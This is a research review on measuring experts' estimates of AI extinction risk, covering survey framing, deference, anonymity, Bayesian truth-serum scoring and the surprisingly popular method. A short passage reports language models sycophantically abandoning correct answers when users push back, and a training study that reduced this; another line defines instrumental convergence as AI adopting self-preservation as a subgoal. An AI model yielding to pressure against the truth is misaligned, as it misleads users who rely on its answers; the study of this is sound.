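Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which estimates of AI risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. The experiment was part of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. In the first version, 912 college graduates answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

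In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a random newborn becoming president of the United States. They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median was 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, and the AI figure was lower than the earlier one by a factor of 600,000.

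The follow-up changed both the examples and the format of the answer. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT disagreed about which change had done more. One expected most of the effect to come from the rare events used as examples. Another thought that odds by themselves make people think of lotteries, while percentages make them think of things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. They agreed on an experiment that could separate the two effects by showing some respondents rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

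None of the examples mentioned anyone's opinion about extinction, but their effect may still be partly social. The choices on a questionnaire can suggest which answers are normal. In AI Impacts' poll, people who answered by pressing buttons gave much lower probabilities than the others. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, thought the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Someone who has just seen a list of one-in-a-million events might likewise conclude that the researchers expect a tiny number.

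AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI's 5% figure comes from researchers who believe the risk is much smaller. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.0001% and wants to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had also meant a minuscule number. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't, even though they had had more time to compare the risk with other rare events. AI Impacts also notes that the large drop had been observed only once, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more reliable.

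These are good replies to the claim that respondents have a tiny number in mind and express it badly, but they work less well for respondents who have no number in mind. Someone whose belief is roughly "possible but unlikely" might sincerely write 5% on one form and one in a million on another. That would be a problem for any method of recovering independent impressions, since these people may have no definite impression to recover.

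### Four months of discussion in the XPT

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither of the XPT's two groups materially moved the other in four months of discussion. If forecasters readily followed others, the groups should have moved closer together.

In the picture experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, participants who moved toward their neighbors' estimates went at least a quarter of the way on average. If experts and superforecasters had each moved a quarter of the way toward the other group's median once, the gap between their medians of 3% and 0.38% would have halved.

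Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants sought evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and that they could do so because no embarrassing feedback on their accuracy was coming soon. People strongly convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated others' long-range forecasts, which could reflect projection.

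Participants had more mundane explanations. The discussion took place in written comments, and one participant often waited more than a week for a response, by which time the details had faded from memory. Teams had about a dozen people, most known only by a username, who had to divide their attention among 59 questions. A commenter on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. More active discussion might have changed more minds. One participant also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

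Experts who ignore outsiders may still defer to their peers. An AI expert's idea of what her field believes comes mainly from other AI experts, so superforecasters could have had little effect on it. Members of each group can defer heavily to one another while the two groups stay far apart. A better test would be whether forecasts within each group moved closer together during the tournament. That test would still miss any earlier deference, because an expert who had absorbed her colleagues' views over ten years would have had little left to absorb in four months.

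It is also not obvious that either group should have deferred to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Resistance may also come with experience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. After the talk, Greg Kestin, a physics educator at Harvard, raised counterarguments in a discussion, and then the audience asked questions. Roughly 180 people were present, and 89 of them could be matched between the anonymous surveys taken before and after the event.

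The participants' median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with the experts.

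The audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group that missed the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. They also measured the effect of an hour of argument, not of learning what others believe. But if newcomers' estimates are easier to change in general, peer influence should be strongest among survey respondents who have thought least about AI risk.

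### Respondents who had barely thought about the question

ESPAI has many such respondents, and their median for extinction or disempowerment matched the whole sample's 5%.

This agreement could be evidence for or against peer influence. People who have hardly discussed a subject have had little chance to learn what their colleagues think about it, so they may have reached 5% by themselves. But they also had the least to go on, and may have relied on a vague memory that experts say 5% or 10%.

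ESPAI's history is some evidence against the idea that respondents repeat a figure they remember. The median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in the first round, in 2016, when there were no earlier ESPAI results to remember. Estimates from other sources existed but had received much less publicity than they have since. The 2016 result fits better with respondents choosing a conventional small percentage, or with a real and stable opinion in the field. However, some respondents in 2023 may have been repeating a number they had read.

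The agreement between the medians is also less striking than it looks, because so many people choose the same round numbers. In answering a different criticism, AI Impacts calculated that if enough of the least concerned respondents had dropped out to put the true median at what is now the 45th percentile, it would still be 5%. At least one respondent in twenty therefore gave exactly 5%, and two groups with noticeably different opinions could both have a median of 5%. Comparing the full distributions, particularly the shares of people below 1% and above 10%, would reveal more.

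*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence about how much experts know about AI safety ideas. Field invited 1,090 people to answer a survey and received 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academic researchers. A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or had only heard the name. For 63%, the same was true of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to adopt common subgoals such as self-preservation. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

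So some experts agreed that the danger deserves attention without knowing the usual arguments for it. They may have picked up the concern from colleagues, or reached it from general knowledge of the technology, since people can worry about powerful machines without knowing the term "instrumental convergence." The experts least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. If everyone who lacked an argument had borrowed the same worried consensus, these experts should have been about as worried as the rest. They could still have been following a more skeptical consensus among their own colleagues.

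Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages and measured their agreement with statements before and after reading it. One passage was by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author, and another was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Because none of the passages gave a consensus figure, the experiment could test whether arguments persuade experts, but not whether their colleagues' estimates do. Adding a fifth group that read only a survey result would have been a small change. In 2022, a commenter on the original deference post had proposed a similar test, which would ask people for a probability, show them somebody else's, and measure how much they changed their own.

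### Reluctance to state an extreme number

Forecasters occasionally describe feeling this pressure. One respondent to an anonymous survey of AI risk researchers recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% for outcomes to which they expected reputable colleagues to give only 10%, but entered 65% anyway. But after two conversations with people who might be put off by a high number, the respondent noticed that they had given unusually low probabilities.

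If anonymity helps, as this suggests, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than people give under their own names. In an anonymous 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk, the median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. That was higher than most estimates people in the field had published. But three other anonymous surveys had asked roughly similar questions and found lower numbers, so anonymity can't fully explain the difference.

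One of those other surveys had 75 respondents, who gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. It offered a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, while the 44 respondents to the first survey could enter any probability. Among respondents who gave an affiliation, five of 27 in the first survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the second. Given these differences, the gap between the medians is weak evidence about anyone's willingness to state an extreme view.

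The XPT suggests the opposite, since the people most convinced of AI risk gave their most extreme forecasts on long-range questions. A fear of looking foolish might have restrained them more on short-range questions, where they could soon be proved wrong. Others may still have lowered their forecasts, as the participant with the 22% estimate suspected. Surveys could measure this kind of pressure directly by telling a random half of respondents that their answers will be published under their names, although many researchers might then decline to answer.

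## Truth-serum scoring: rewarding honest answers without knowing the truth

Paying reluctant respondents to be honest is difficult because nobody can check whether a stated probability is the one they privately hold. The Bayesian truth serum, which MIT professor Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, is a way around this problem. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each option. She earns more if her answer is more common than respondents collectively predicted, and more if her own predictions are accurate. The organizers can calculate both rewards without knowing the correct answer.

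Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that, under the truth serum's assumptions, the honest answer has the highest expected score whether a respondent thinks her opinion is common or rare. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would be simpler, but a respondent who suspected she was in the minority would then do better by lying.

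### The two parts of the score

The *information score* depends on which answer a respondent gives:

information score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

Here k is her answer, x̄ₖ is the share of all respondents who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product.) The score is positive if the answer is more common than predicted and negative if less common.

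Suppose a survey of AI researchers includes the question "Is the risk of extinction at least 10%?" and 40% say yes, while the geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 25%. For no, the actual share is 60% and the geometric mean is 74%. (The two means don't add up to 100% because geometric means are lower than ordinary averages when predictions differ.) With natural logarithms, the scores are:

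yes: log(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47

no: log(0.60 / 0.74) = −0.21

Yes scores higher even though most people said no.

The *prediction score* depends on the respondent's meta-prediction:

prediction score = α × Σₖ x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

Here yₖ is the share she predicted for answer k, Σₖ adds up over all the answers, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The highest possible prediction score is zero, which a respondent gets by predicting every share exactly. With α = 1, a respondent who predicted 35% yes loses 0.005 points, while one who predicted 10% loses 0.31. If the first answered yes and the second answered no, their totals are +0.46 and −0.52. When α is 1, the totals of all respondents add up to zero, so one respondent can gain points only if others lose them.

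### Why honesty can be the best strategy

The score assumes, as Dawes argued in the debate about false consensus, that a person's own view is evidence about what others think. People who hold a view should therefore expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. A respondent who holds the view will think the average meta-prediction is too low, because people who disagree with her have pulled it down, so she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common.

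Suppose everyone knows that the share of researchers who privately put the risk at 10% or more is either 10% or 40%, and would consider the two equally likely if they had no view of their own. Researchers who put the risk that high are four times as common if the share is 40%, so one of them gives the 40% share a probability of 0.8. Her meta-prediction for yes is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. A researcher who puts the risk lower gives the 40% share a probability of 0.4, and her meta-prediction for yes is 22%, so both researchers expect yes to be the minority answer.

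If everyone answers honestly and the share is 40%, yes scores +0.42 and no scores −0.20. If the share is 10%, yes scores −0.83 and no scores +0.16. Weighting these by each researcher's probabilities gives her expected information score:

| Private view | If she answers yes | If she answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is at least 10% | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Risk is below 10% | −0.33 | +0.02 |

Honesty is the better choice for both. It is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that no respondent can expect to gain by lying if she believes the others are honest.

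The first researcher expects to gain about 0.3 points by telling the truth. At $1.50 a point, which Weaver and Prelec paid in one of their experiments, that comes to 45 cents. Organizers can multiply the payments by any amount, but the payments would have to outweigh any embarrassment she expects from answering yes.

The survey also needs answer options narrow enough to separate a respondent's private estimate from the one she reports. If the question is only whether the risk is at least 10%, a researcher who believes 40% but would report 10% answers yes either way, so the scoring gives her no reason to report her real estimate. Organizers would need several ranges, such as under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20% and above 20%, and each respondent would have to predict what share of the group would choose each one.

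### Assumptions and other equilibria

Prelec's proof assumes that the sample is so large that no single answer noticeably changes the share of people giving each answer, and that people with different views expect different answers from their peers. These conditions seem manageable. ESPAI has thousands of respondents, and in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments the scores favored truthful answers even with samples of 10 to 36 people.

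A stronger assumption is that everyone starts from the same belief about how opinions are distributed and updates it correctly, so people with the same view should make the same meta-prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that like-minded people's predictions vary considerably in practice.

In a survey about AI risk, this failure could reward lying. A researcher might privately put the risk above 10% but think that only 15% of her peers agree, and that news coverage has misled the others into expecting 30% to agree. She would then expect an honest yes to score log(0.15/0.30) = −0.69 and a no to score log(0.85/0.70) = +0.19. If she understands the scoring, she has an incentive to say no. The misperception she attributes to her peers is the kind that organizers would want to correct.

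Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. Suppose everyone answers no regardless of what they believe and expects everyone else to do the same. If respondents still predict a 1% share for yes, to be safe, a single honest yes among 2,778 answers would score about −3.3. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, prove that a group can't raise its information score above the honest level by agreeing on a common answering rule. That removes one reason to collude, but respondents could still end up in the dishonest equilibrium if they assume that everyone else will give the respectable answer.

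Truth-serum scoring also has practical drawbacks. *Eliciting health beliefs*, a 2026 paper on measuring beliefs that nobody can verify, notes that asking respondents to predict other people's answers adds mental effort and makes the payment harder to understand.

### Variants with weaker requirements

Mytsyk and colleagues describe a robust truth serum, designed by Witkowski and Parkes, that keeps its guarantee in small groups but allows only two answers. To score a respondent, the rule takes a second respondent's meta-prediction and raises it if the first said yes or lowers it if she said no. It then pays her according to how well the adjusted figure predicts a third person's answer. If her view is evidence about what others think, she expects an honest answer to move the figure in the right direction. A later version handles more than two answers.

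Choice-matching, by Cvitanić and colleagues, pays a respondent partly for the accuracy of her own meta-prediction and partly for the average accuracy of the meta-predictions made by everyone who gave the same answer. She thinks her own prediction is the best, and she expects people who share her view to predict as she does, so she wants to be grouped with them. Baillon's Bayesian markets don't require meta-predictions. People who answer yes may buy an asset whose value is the share of yes answers, and people who answer no may sell it. A person who privately leans toward yes expects a higher share than someone who leans toward no, so she would rather buy.

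The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* lists experimental evidence for Bayesian markets but none for choice-matching. The original truth serum has a much longer experimental record.

### Experiments with invented films and real misconduct

To catch people bluffing, Weaver and Prelec showed participants a list of brands, films, scientific terms and world leaders, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognized. In the first experiment, $25 went to each person in the top-scoring third of the truth-serum group and to a random third of the control group. In the second, participants were paid for each item and saw the payment right away. Some groups in each experiment also earned 10 or 25 cents for every item they said they recognized, which gave them a reason to lie. The table shows how often participants claimed to recognize invented items.

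| Experiment | Control | Control, paid to exaggerate | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (133 people) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second (117 people) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

Participants in the truth-serum groups claimed to recognize nearly as many real items as the control groups did, so they weren't simply denying everything. In a further experiment, 70 people were all paid to exaggerate. Those who had signed an oath of honesty claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, while those with truth-serum payments claimed to recognize 21%.

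The scores depended on how other people behaved. Weaver and Prelec's first experiment included a control group that was paid to exaggerate. They calculated afterward what the truth serum would have paid this group, and claiming to know an invented item would have earned +0.23 on average. The group had exaggerated more than its members predicted, so the truth serum would have rewarded lies for being surprisingly common.

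Weaver and Prelec also tried a question of opinion. In groups totaling 114 people, participants voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts. Support was 76% when the vote was hypothetical and 44% when it was binding. When a hypothetical vote came with truth-serum payments, support was 47%, close to the binding result.

Prelec and two colleagues had meanwhile tested the method on academic psychologists. They emailed an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices to 5,964 psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 responded. The researchers could not pay anonymous respondents according to their scores, so they gave money to charity instead. The size of the donation depended on the respondent's truth-serum score in one group but not in the other.

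The scoring increased the share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, from 15.6% to 22.5%. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Changes for the other eight practices were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Admissions of falsifying data, for example, rose from 0.6% to 1.7%. Excluding falsification, the average admission rate rose from 33.0% to 36.6%.

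The psychologists' survey is the most like ESPAI of these experiments, because it asked busy academics to answer an emailed questionnaire about something that could affect their reputation. The increase was larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend, as we'd expect if people had been hiding them. But nobody knows the true rates, so we can take the higher figures as more honest only if we assume that hardly anyone confesses to misconduct they didn't commit. We can't make a similar assumption about AI risk, because one researcher may be hiding a 40% estimate and another an estimate of one in a million. Organizers therefore couldn't tell from the direction of a change whether the answers had become more honest.

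### Whether the scoring or the warning does the work

Experimenters usually tell participants that MIT researchers have developed an algorithm for detecting truthful answers. That might make participants more careful even if the algorithm did nothing. In an older technique called the bogus pipeline, psychologists attach people to a machine and falsely claim that it detects lies. *Unraveling honest responding*, a 2026 review of methods for reducing socially desirable answers, lists deception among the technique's drawbacks. The truth serum's scores and payments are real, but most participants have to take the description of the algorithm on trust, as they do with the fake machine.

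*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested whether truth-serum scoring makes people more honest. Online workers flipped a coin five times and earned an extra cent for every head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43% tails. Another 1,822 people were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would earn 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, closing a little over half of the gap to the expected 50%.

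These workers never saw their scores, and Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty may explain the improvement. The task makes that explanation more likely, because the result of a fair coin flip is no evidence about other people's flips. If everyone reported honestly, the score would therefore give nobody a reason to prefer the truth.

Frank and colleagues then had about 3,000 people report dice rolls, with higher reported rolls earning more. Two groups received truth-serum scoring, but only one saw the current scores next to each option. Both were more honest than the control group. The group that saw the scores came slightly closer to an honest distribution of rolls, but the difference between the two was not significant. Raising the control group's expected pay to match theirs did not make it more honest, so the extra money alone doesn't explain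 the results.

Weaver and Prelec have better evidence for the score itself. They gave 27 people truth-serum payments after each item without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. Participants claimed fewer invented items over time, and significantly fewer in the last quarter of the questionnaire than the earlier control group. So people can learn from the payments alone, at least when they answer 60 similar questions with immediate feedback. A survey of AI researchers would have only a handful of questions about extinction, and respondents would probably learn their scores only after it closed.

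Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, separated the effects of the truth serum's components more carefully. They had their plan reviewed before collecting data, and randomly assigned 706 people in the UK to four groups. One group received a flat fee. Another could also win a £1 bonus for high-quality responses. A third predicted other people's answers as well as giving their own, with no bonus. The fourth received the full truth serum. Everyone rated their agreement with seven philosophical statements on subjects such as torture and free will.

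The truth-serum group did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group on any of the seven, although one comparison narrowly missed the threshold. An earlier experiment by Schoenegger had found differences on four of the same seven. The new study was large enough to detect effects of about that size, but it could have missed smaller ones. The result is also less discouraging because few people have a motive to lie about determinism. *Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) likewise found that truth-serum payments had no effect on ordinary questions about health and happiness, where the answers were already of good quality.

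The evidence is more worrying for questions on which people do have something to hide. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They had planned the analysis in advance and expected the truth serum to increase agreement, but agreement fell by about a third of a standard deviation, from 25 on a 50-point scale to about 23. Paying half of the bonus midway through, to convince people that the payments were real, made no difference.

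Neville and Williams suggest that participants who knew the researchers would judge their answers may have tried harder to give acceptable ones. Alternatively, the researchers may have misjudged which answers were honest. In a fairly young sample, agreeing that young people are more productive at work may have been the reflexive answer, and disagreeing may have been the more considered one.

If the first explanation is right, the truth serum could backfire in a survey about AI. A researcher told that an algorithm will rate her truthfulness may think the safest way to look truthful is to give a moderate figure close to everyone else's. Organizers could reduce this risk by telling respondents that unusual answers can score well and showing them an example in which the minority answer scores highest.

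Mytsyk and colleagues recently tested the truth-serum score on language models rather than people. Language models often give in when a user disputes a correct answer. They sampled a group of answers to the same true-or-false question from one model, each with a prediction of the group's answers, and used the score as a training reward. The share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers as a reference.

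The scoring clearly reduced the flipping in that case, but perhaps not for the reason in Prelec's theory. A robust truth serum, which also makes honesty an equilibrium, did not reduce it. Another rule that gives extra reward for rare answers did, without requiring any predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers matters more than the honest equilibrium. Training also adjusts a model over many rounds of reward, which is closer to Weaver and Prelec's 60 items with feedback than to a survey that people fill in once.

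### Sincere answers that the score cannot correct

Truth-serum payments made little difference for three of Weaver and Prelec's invented items. Even with payments for honesty, 54% of participants claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy* and 36% the film *School for Dogs*, about the same rates as in the control group. All three resemble something real, and Weaver and Prelec think that many participants sincerely believed they had come across them. If so, paying those participants for honesty would not have changed their answers.

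The vision researcher who moved from 1% to 4% after deferring to a mistaken consensus figure is in the same position. If she is asked whether the risk is at least 3%, she will honestly say yes. If thousands of colleagues have deferred to the same figure, they will say yes too. The truth serum will reward that answer whenever it is more common than predicted, and it gives none of them a reason to report the estimate they held before deferring, such as her 1%.

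Strong deference also weakens the incentive to be honest, because it removes the private differences of opinion that the method depends on. If everyone gave full weight to one published number, all respondents would hold the same view and expect the same answer from one another. They would learn nothing new about their peers from their own views, and because they would predict the answers correctly, every answer would score zero.

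It is less clear whether truth-serum payments reduce anchoring. Weaver and Prelec expect some unconscious biases to resist even large payments. But when Baillon and colleagues filled in answers in advance for participants to keep or change, the payments made people less likely to be swayed by these defaults in the questions about well-being. People can often correct a preset answer about their own happiness by thinking for a moment, whereas an AI researcher who thinks harder about extinction may find nothing more definite than the number she remembers. Payments might still help the respondents, probably including some in ESPAI, who would otherwise write the first percentage that comes to mind.

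So the truth serum is best suited to reducing reluctance to look extreme, but anonymity is a cheaper way to do that. Weaver and Prelec note that anonymity may work better than payments on embarrassing subjects, and that the two are hard to combine because each person's payment depends on their answers. ESPAI could donate to charity instead of paying respondents, as the psychologists' survey did, but if its respondents already trust its confidentiality, there may be little reluctance left to remove.

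### Asking for independent impressions

Organizers could ask the vision researcher, "Setting aside what other people believe, what probability do your own evidence and reasoning support?" They could then ask for her all-things-considered view. She has no motive to hide the 1%, so she would probably report it even for a flat fee, and the wording of the question would help more than the payment. Truth-serum scoring would help only with respondents whose own impression is embarrassing, or who want to seem more independent than they are.

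In theory, the scoring works as well for impressions as for any other private opinion. It may even work better, since impressions vary more than answers that everyone has moved toward the same consensus. But the meta-prediction becomes harder, because the researcher would have to predict what her colleagues would say if they ignored one another's views, and most of what she hears from them has already been adjusted toward those views.

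She may also be unable to separate her own two numbers, and money can't help someone recover an impression she no longer has.

The order of the questions could matter too, because the truth serum requires people to think about their peers, which may increase the influence that organizers want to remove. Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak signs of this. Predicting other people's answers alongside giving one's own shifted the distribution on one of the seven statements, but the difference was not significant in their alternative tests. Organizers can reduce the risk by collecting all personal answers before mentioning predictions. They could also ask only a random subset of respondents for predictions and use those to score everyone, which Weaver and Prelec consider sufficient in theory and which would spare most respondents from having to think about the consensus.

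An experiment could test both remedies at once by adding them to the randomized design described earlier, in which each half of the respondents sees a different figure from the 2023 survey. Within each half, some respondents would give their independent impression and others their all-things-considered view. Some in each of these groups would receive truth-serum payments, and the rest would receive a flat fee. If the figure affected all-things-considered views but not impressions, respondents were probably deferring to others and could set that deference aside when asked. If it affected answers only among those paid a flat fee, they were probably reluctant to stand out. An effect in every group would suggest anchoring, or that respondents can't tell their impressions from their all-things-considered views.

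With 3,500 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment would need 28,000 respondents, more than ESPAI invited in 2023. It would be more realistic to start with the public, using questions whose answers the organizers know but most participants don't. The organizers could then also check whether the average of the independent impressions was more accurate.

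## Surprisingly popular answers: theory and tests

The truth serum encourages honesty by paying people for surprisingly common answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) used the same comparison of votes with predictions to decide which answer is correct. The organizers choose the answer that received more votes than respondents predicted on average, even if most people voted against it.

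### The Philadelphia question

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, perhaps because they remember only that it is a large, historic city in that state. A minority says no, probably because they know the capital is Harrisburg. The people who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, while the people who say no expect to be outnumbered. Since both groups predict many yes votes, "no" gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

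The same experiments included a similar question, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports that 68% of respondents said yes, but that respondents predicted, on average, that 89% would. "No" was therefore more popular than predicted (32% rather than 11%), and it was correct, because the capital is Olympia.

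Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't reliably fix such mistakes. Prelec and colleagues show this with simplified models of two questions, the Philadelphia question and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Each model has two possible worlds, one where the correct answer is yes and one where it is no. Respondents don't know which world they are in, but they know what share of people would vote yes in each.

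| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

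The votes and the confidence levels are identical in the two models. An organizer with only those figures would have to give the same answer to both questions and would get one wrong. The predictions supply the missing information, which is how people would have voted if the other answer had been correct.

### Why the correct answer gets more votes than predicted

The proof for two answers has two steps. The first is that the correct answer gets more votes than it would have received if it had been wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, provided that people who vote for an answer consider it more probable than people who vote against it:

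(votes for an answer if it is correct) / (votes for it if it is wrong) = (odds its voters give it) / (odds from common knowledge alone)

In the Philadelphia model, the odds on no are 5 to 7 given common knowledge alone. People who vote no have additional evidence and put the odds on no at 5 to 1. Dividing 5 by 5/7 gives 7, so no gets seven times as many votes when it is correct as when yes is correct (33% instead of about 5%).

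The second step concerns the predictions. A respondent who is unsure which world she is in will predict a no vote between 5% and 33%, closer to the figure for the world she thinks more likely. Nobody predicts more than 33%, and anyone with any doubt predicts less, so the average prediction must be lower than the actual no vote.

This second step requires respondents to know how evidence is distributed in each possible world. Suppose they overestimate how many people have heard of Harrisburg, and think "no" would get 50% of the votes if it were correct and 20% if it were wrong. With the same confidence levels as before, they would predict an average of 35% for "no". The actual 33% is slightly lower, so the rule would choose the wrong answer.

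Prelec and colleagues also assume that the sample is very large, that everyone starts from the same common knowledge, and that respondents' additional evidence is independent once we know which world is actual. Some simpler ways of predicting do no harm. If respondents considered only the world they found more likely, yes voters in the Philadelphia model would predict 95% yes and no voters 67%, and the rule would still choose no. If everyone found the prediction too hard and wrote 50%, the rule would follow the majority.

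Even with ideal respondents, the theorem guarantees only that the surprisingly popular answer is the one best supported by the crowd's evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the answer can be false.

### The first tests

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of question. Three groups at MIT and Princeton, with 51, 32 and 33 members, judged whether the most populous city in each of the 50 US states was its capital. Thirty-nine people recruited online judged 80 general-knowledge statements. In the third study, 25 dermatologists judged from images whether each of 80 skin lesions was benign or malignant. In the fourth, 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students placed 90 modern artworks in price categories.

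Across all 490 decisions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the questions where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than the majority and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be from 490 different questions, because there were only 300, with the same capitals appearing three times and the same artworks twice.

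The results also varied widely by subject. The rule reduced the majority's errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. State capitals suit the rule unusually well because the largest city is the capital in only 17 states. People who guess by city size are therefore misled about many of the others, and anyone who knows the real capital can guess what misled them.

On the general-knowledge statements, respondents mostly predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so their predictions gave the rule little information beyond the votes themselves. The improvement was small even though the organizers had picked statements that were difficult for majority voting, which had been wrong on about half of them in pilot studies.

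In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. The rule depends on the concentrated evidence. If everyone has similar training, as the dermatologists may have had, there may be no better-informed minority to identify.

The art study shows how the surprisingly popular rule can correct for shared information. Respondents could assume that works priced above $30,000 are rare, which made them reluctant to call any particular work expensive. Majority voting made this bias worse. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by judging a work expensive once about a quarter of respondents voted that it was.

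### Forecasts of games and elections

In all of these tests, the correct answer already existed. Lee and colleagues tried the rule on events that hadn't happened yet, the 256 regular-season games of American football's National Football League (NFL) in 2017. Each week they asked 100 online workers to predict the winners and to estimate how many others would agree. They applied the rule to the workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, about 18 a week on average.

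Lee, Danileiko and Vi first reported that the surprisingly popular rule had picked 174 winners, compared with 172.5 for the majority of the same people (a tied vote counted as half). Their *Corrigendum* fixed a coding error and lowered the rule's score to 170, below the majority's. The rule's pick had differed from the majority's in more than 70 games, and it was right in only about half of them.

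Some of those decisions depended on tiny differences. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of respondents picked the Browns and the average prediction was that 20% would, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. In a group of 18, that two-point difference is less than half of one person's vote.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three further studies of forecasts, with plans registered in advance. Participants took knowledge quizzes, because people who call themselves experts may be mistaken. The table shows how many outcomes each method predicted correctly, including the corrected figures from the earlier football study.

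| Events | Forecasters | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 NFL games, 2017 | Self-rated experts | 172.5 | 170 |
| 216 NFL games, 2018 | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
| The same games | Students with high quiz scores | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 US elections, 2018 | All online workers | 87 | 88 |
| The same elections | Self-rated experts | 85 | 79 |
| The same elections | Workers with high quiz scores | 87.5 | 91 |
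| 465 basketball games, 2019 | Mostly basketball fans and sports bettors | 306.5 | 313 |

The rule beat the majority in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge: the two with high quiz scores and the basketball forecasters, who scored far above ordinary students on a quiz. Across the 791 events these groups forecast, the rule got 12.5 more right than the majority did. This reduced errors by about 5%, compared with 21% in the original tests. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were more accurate than the rule in all three studies.

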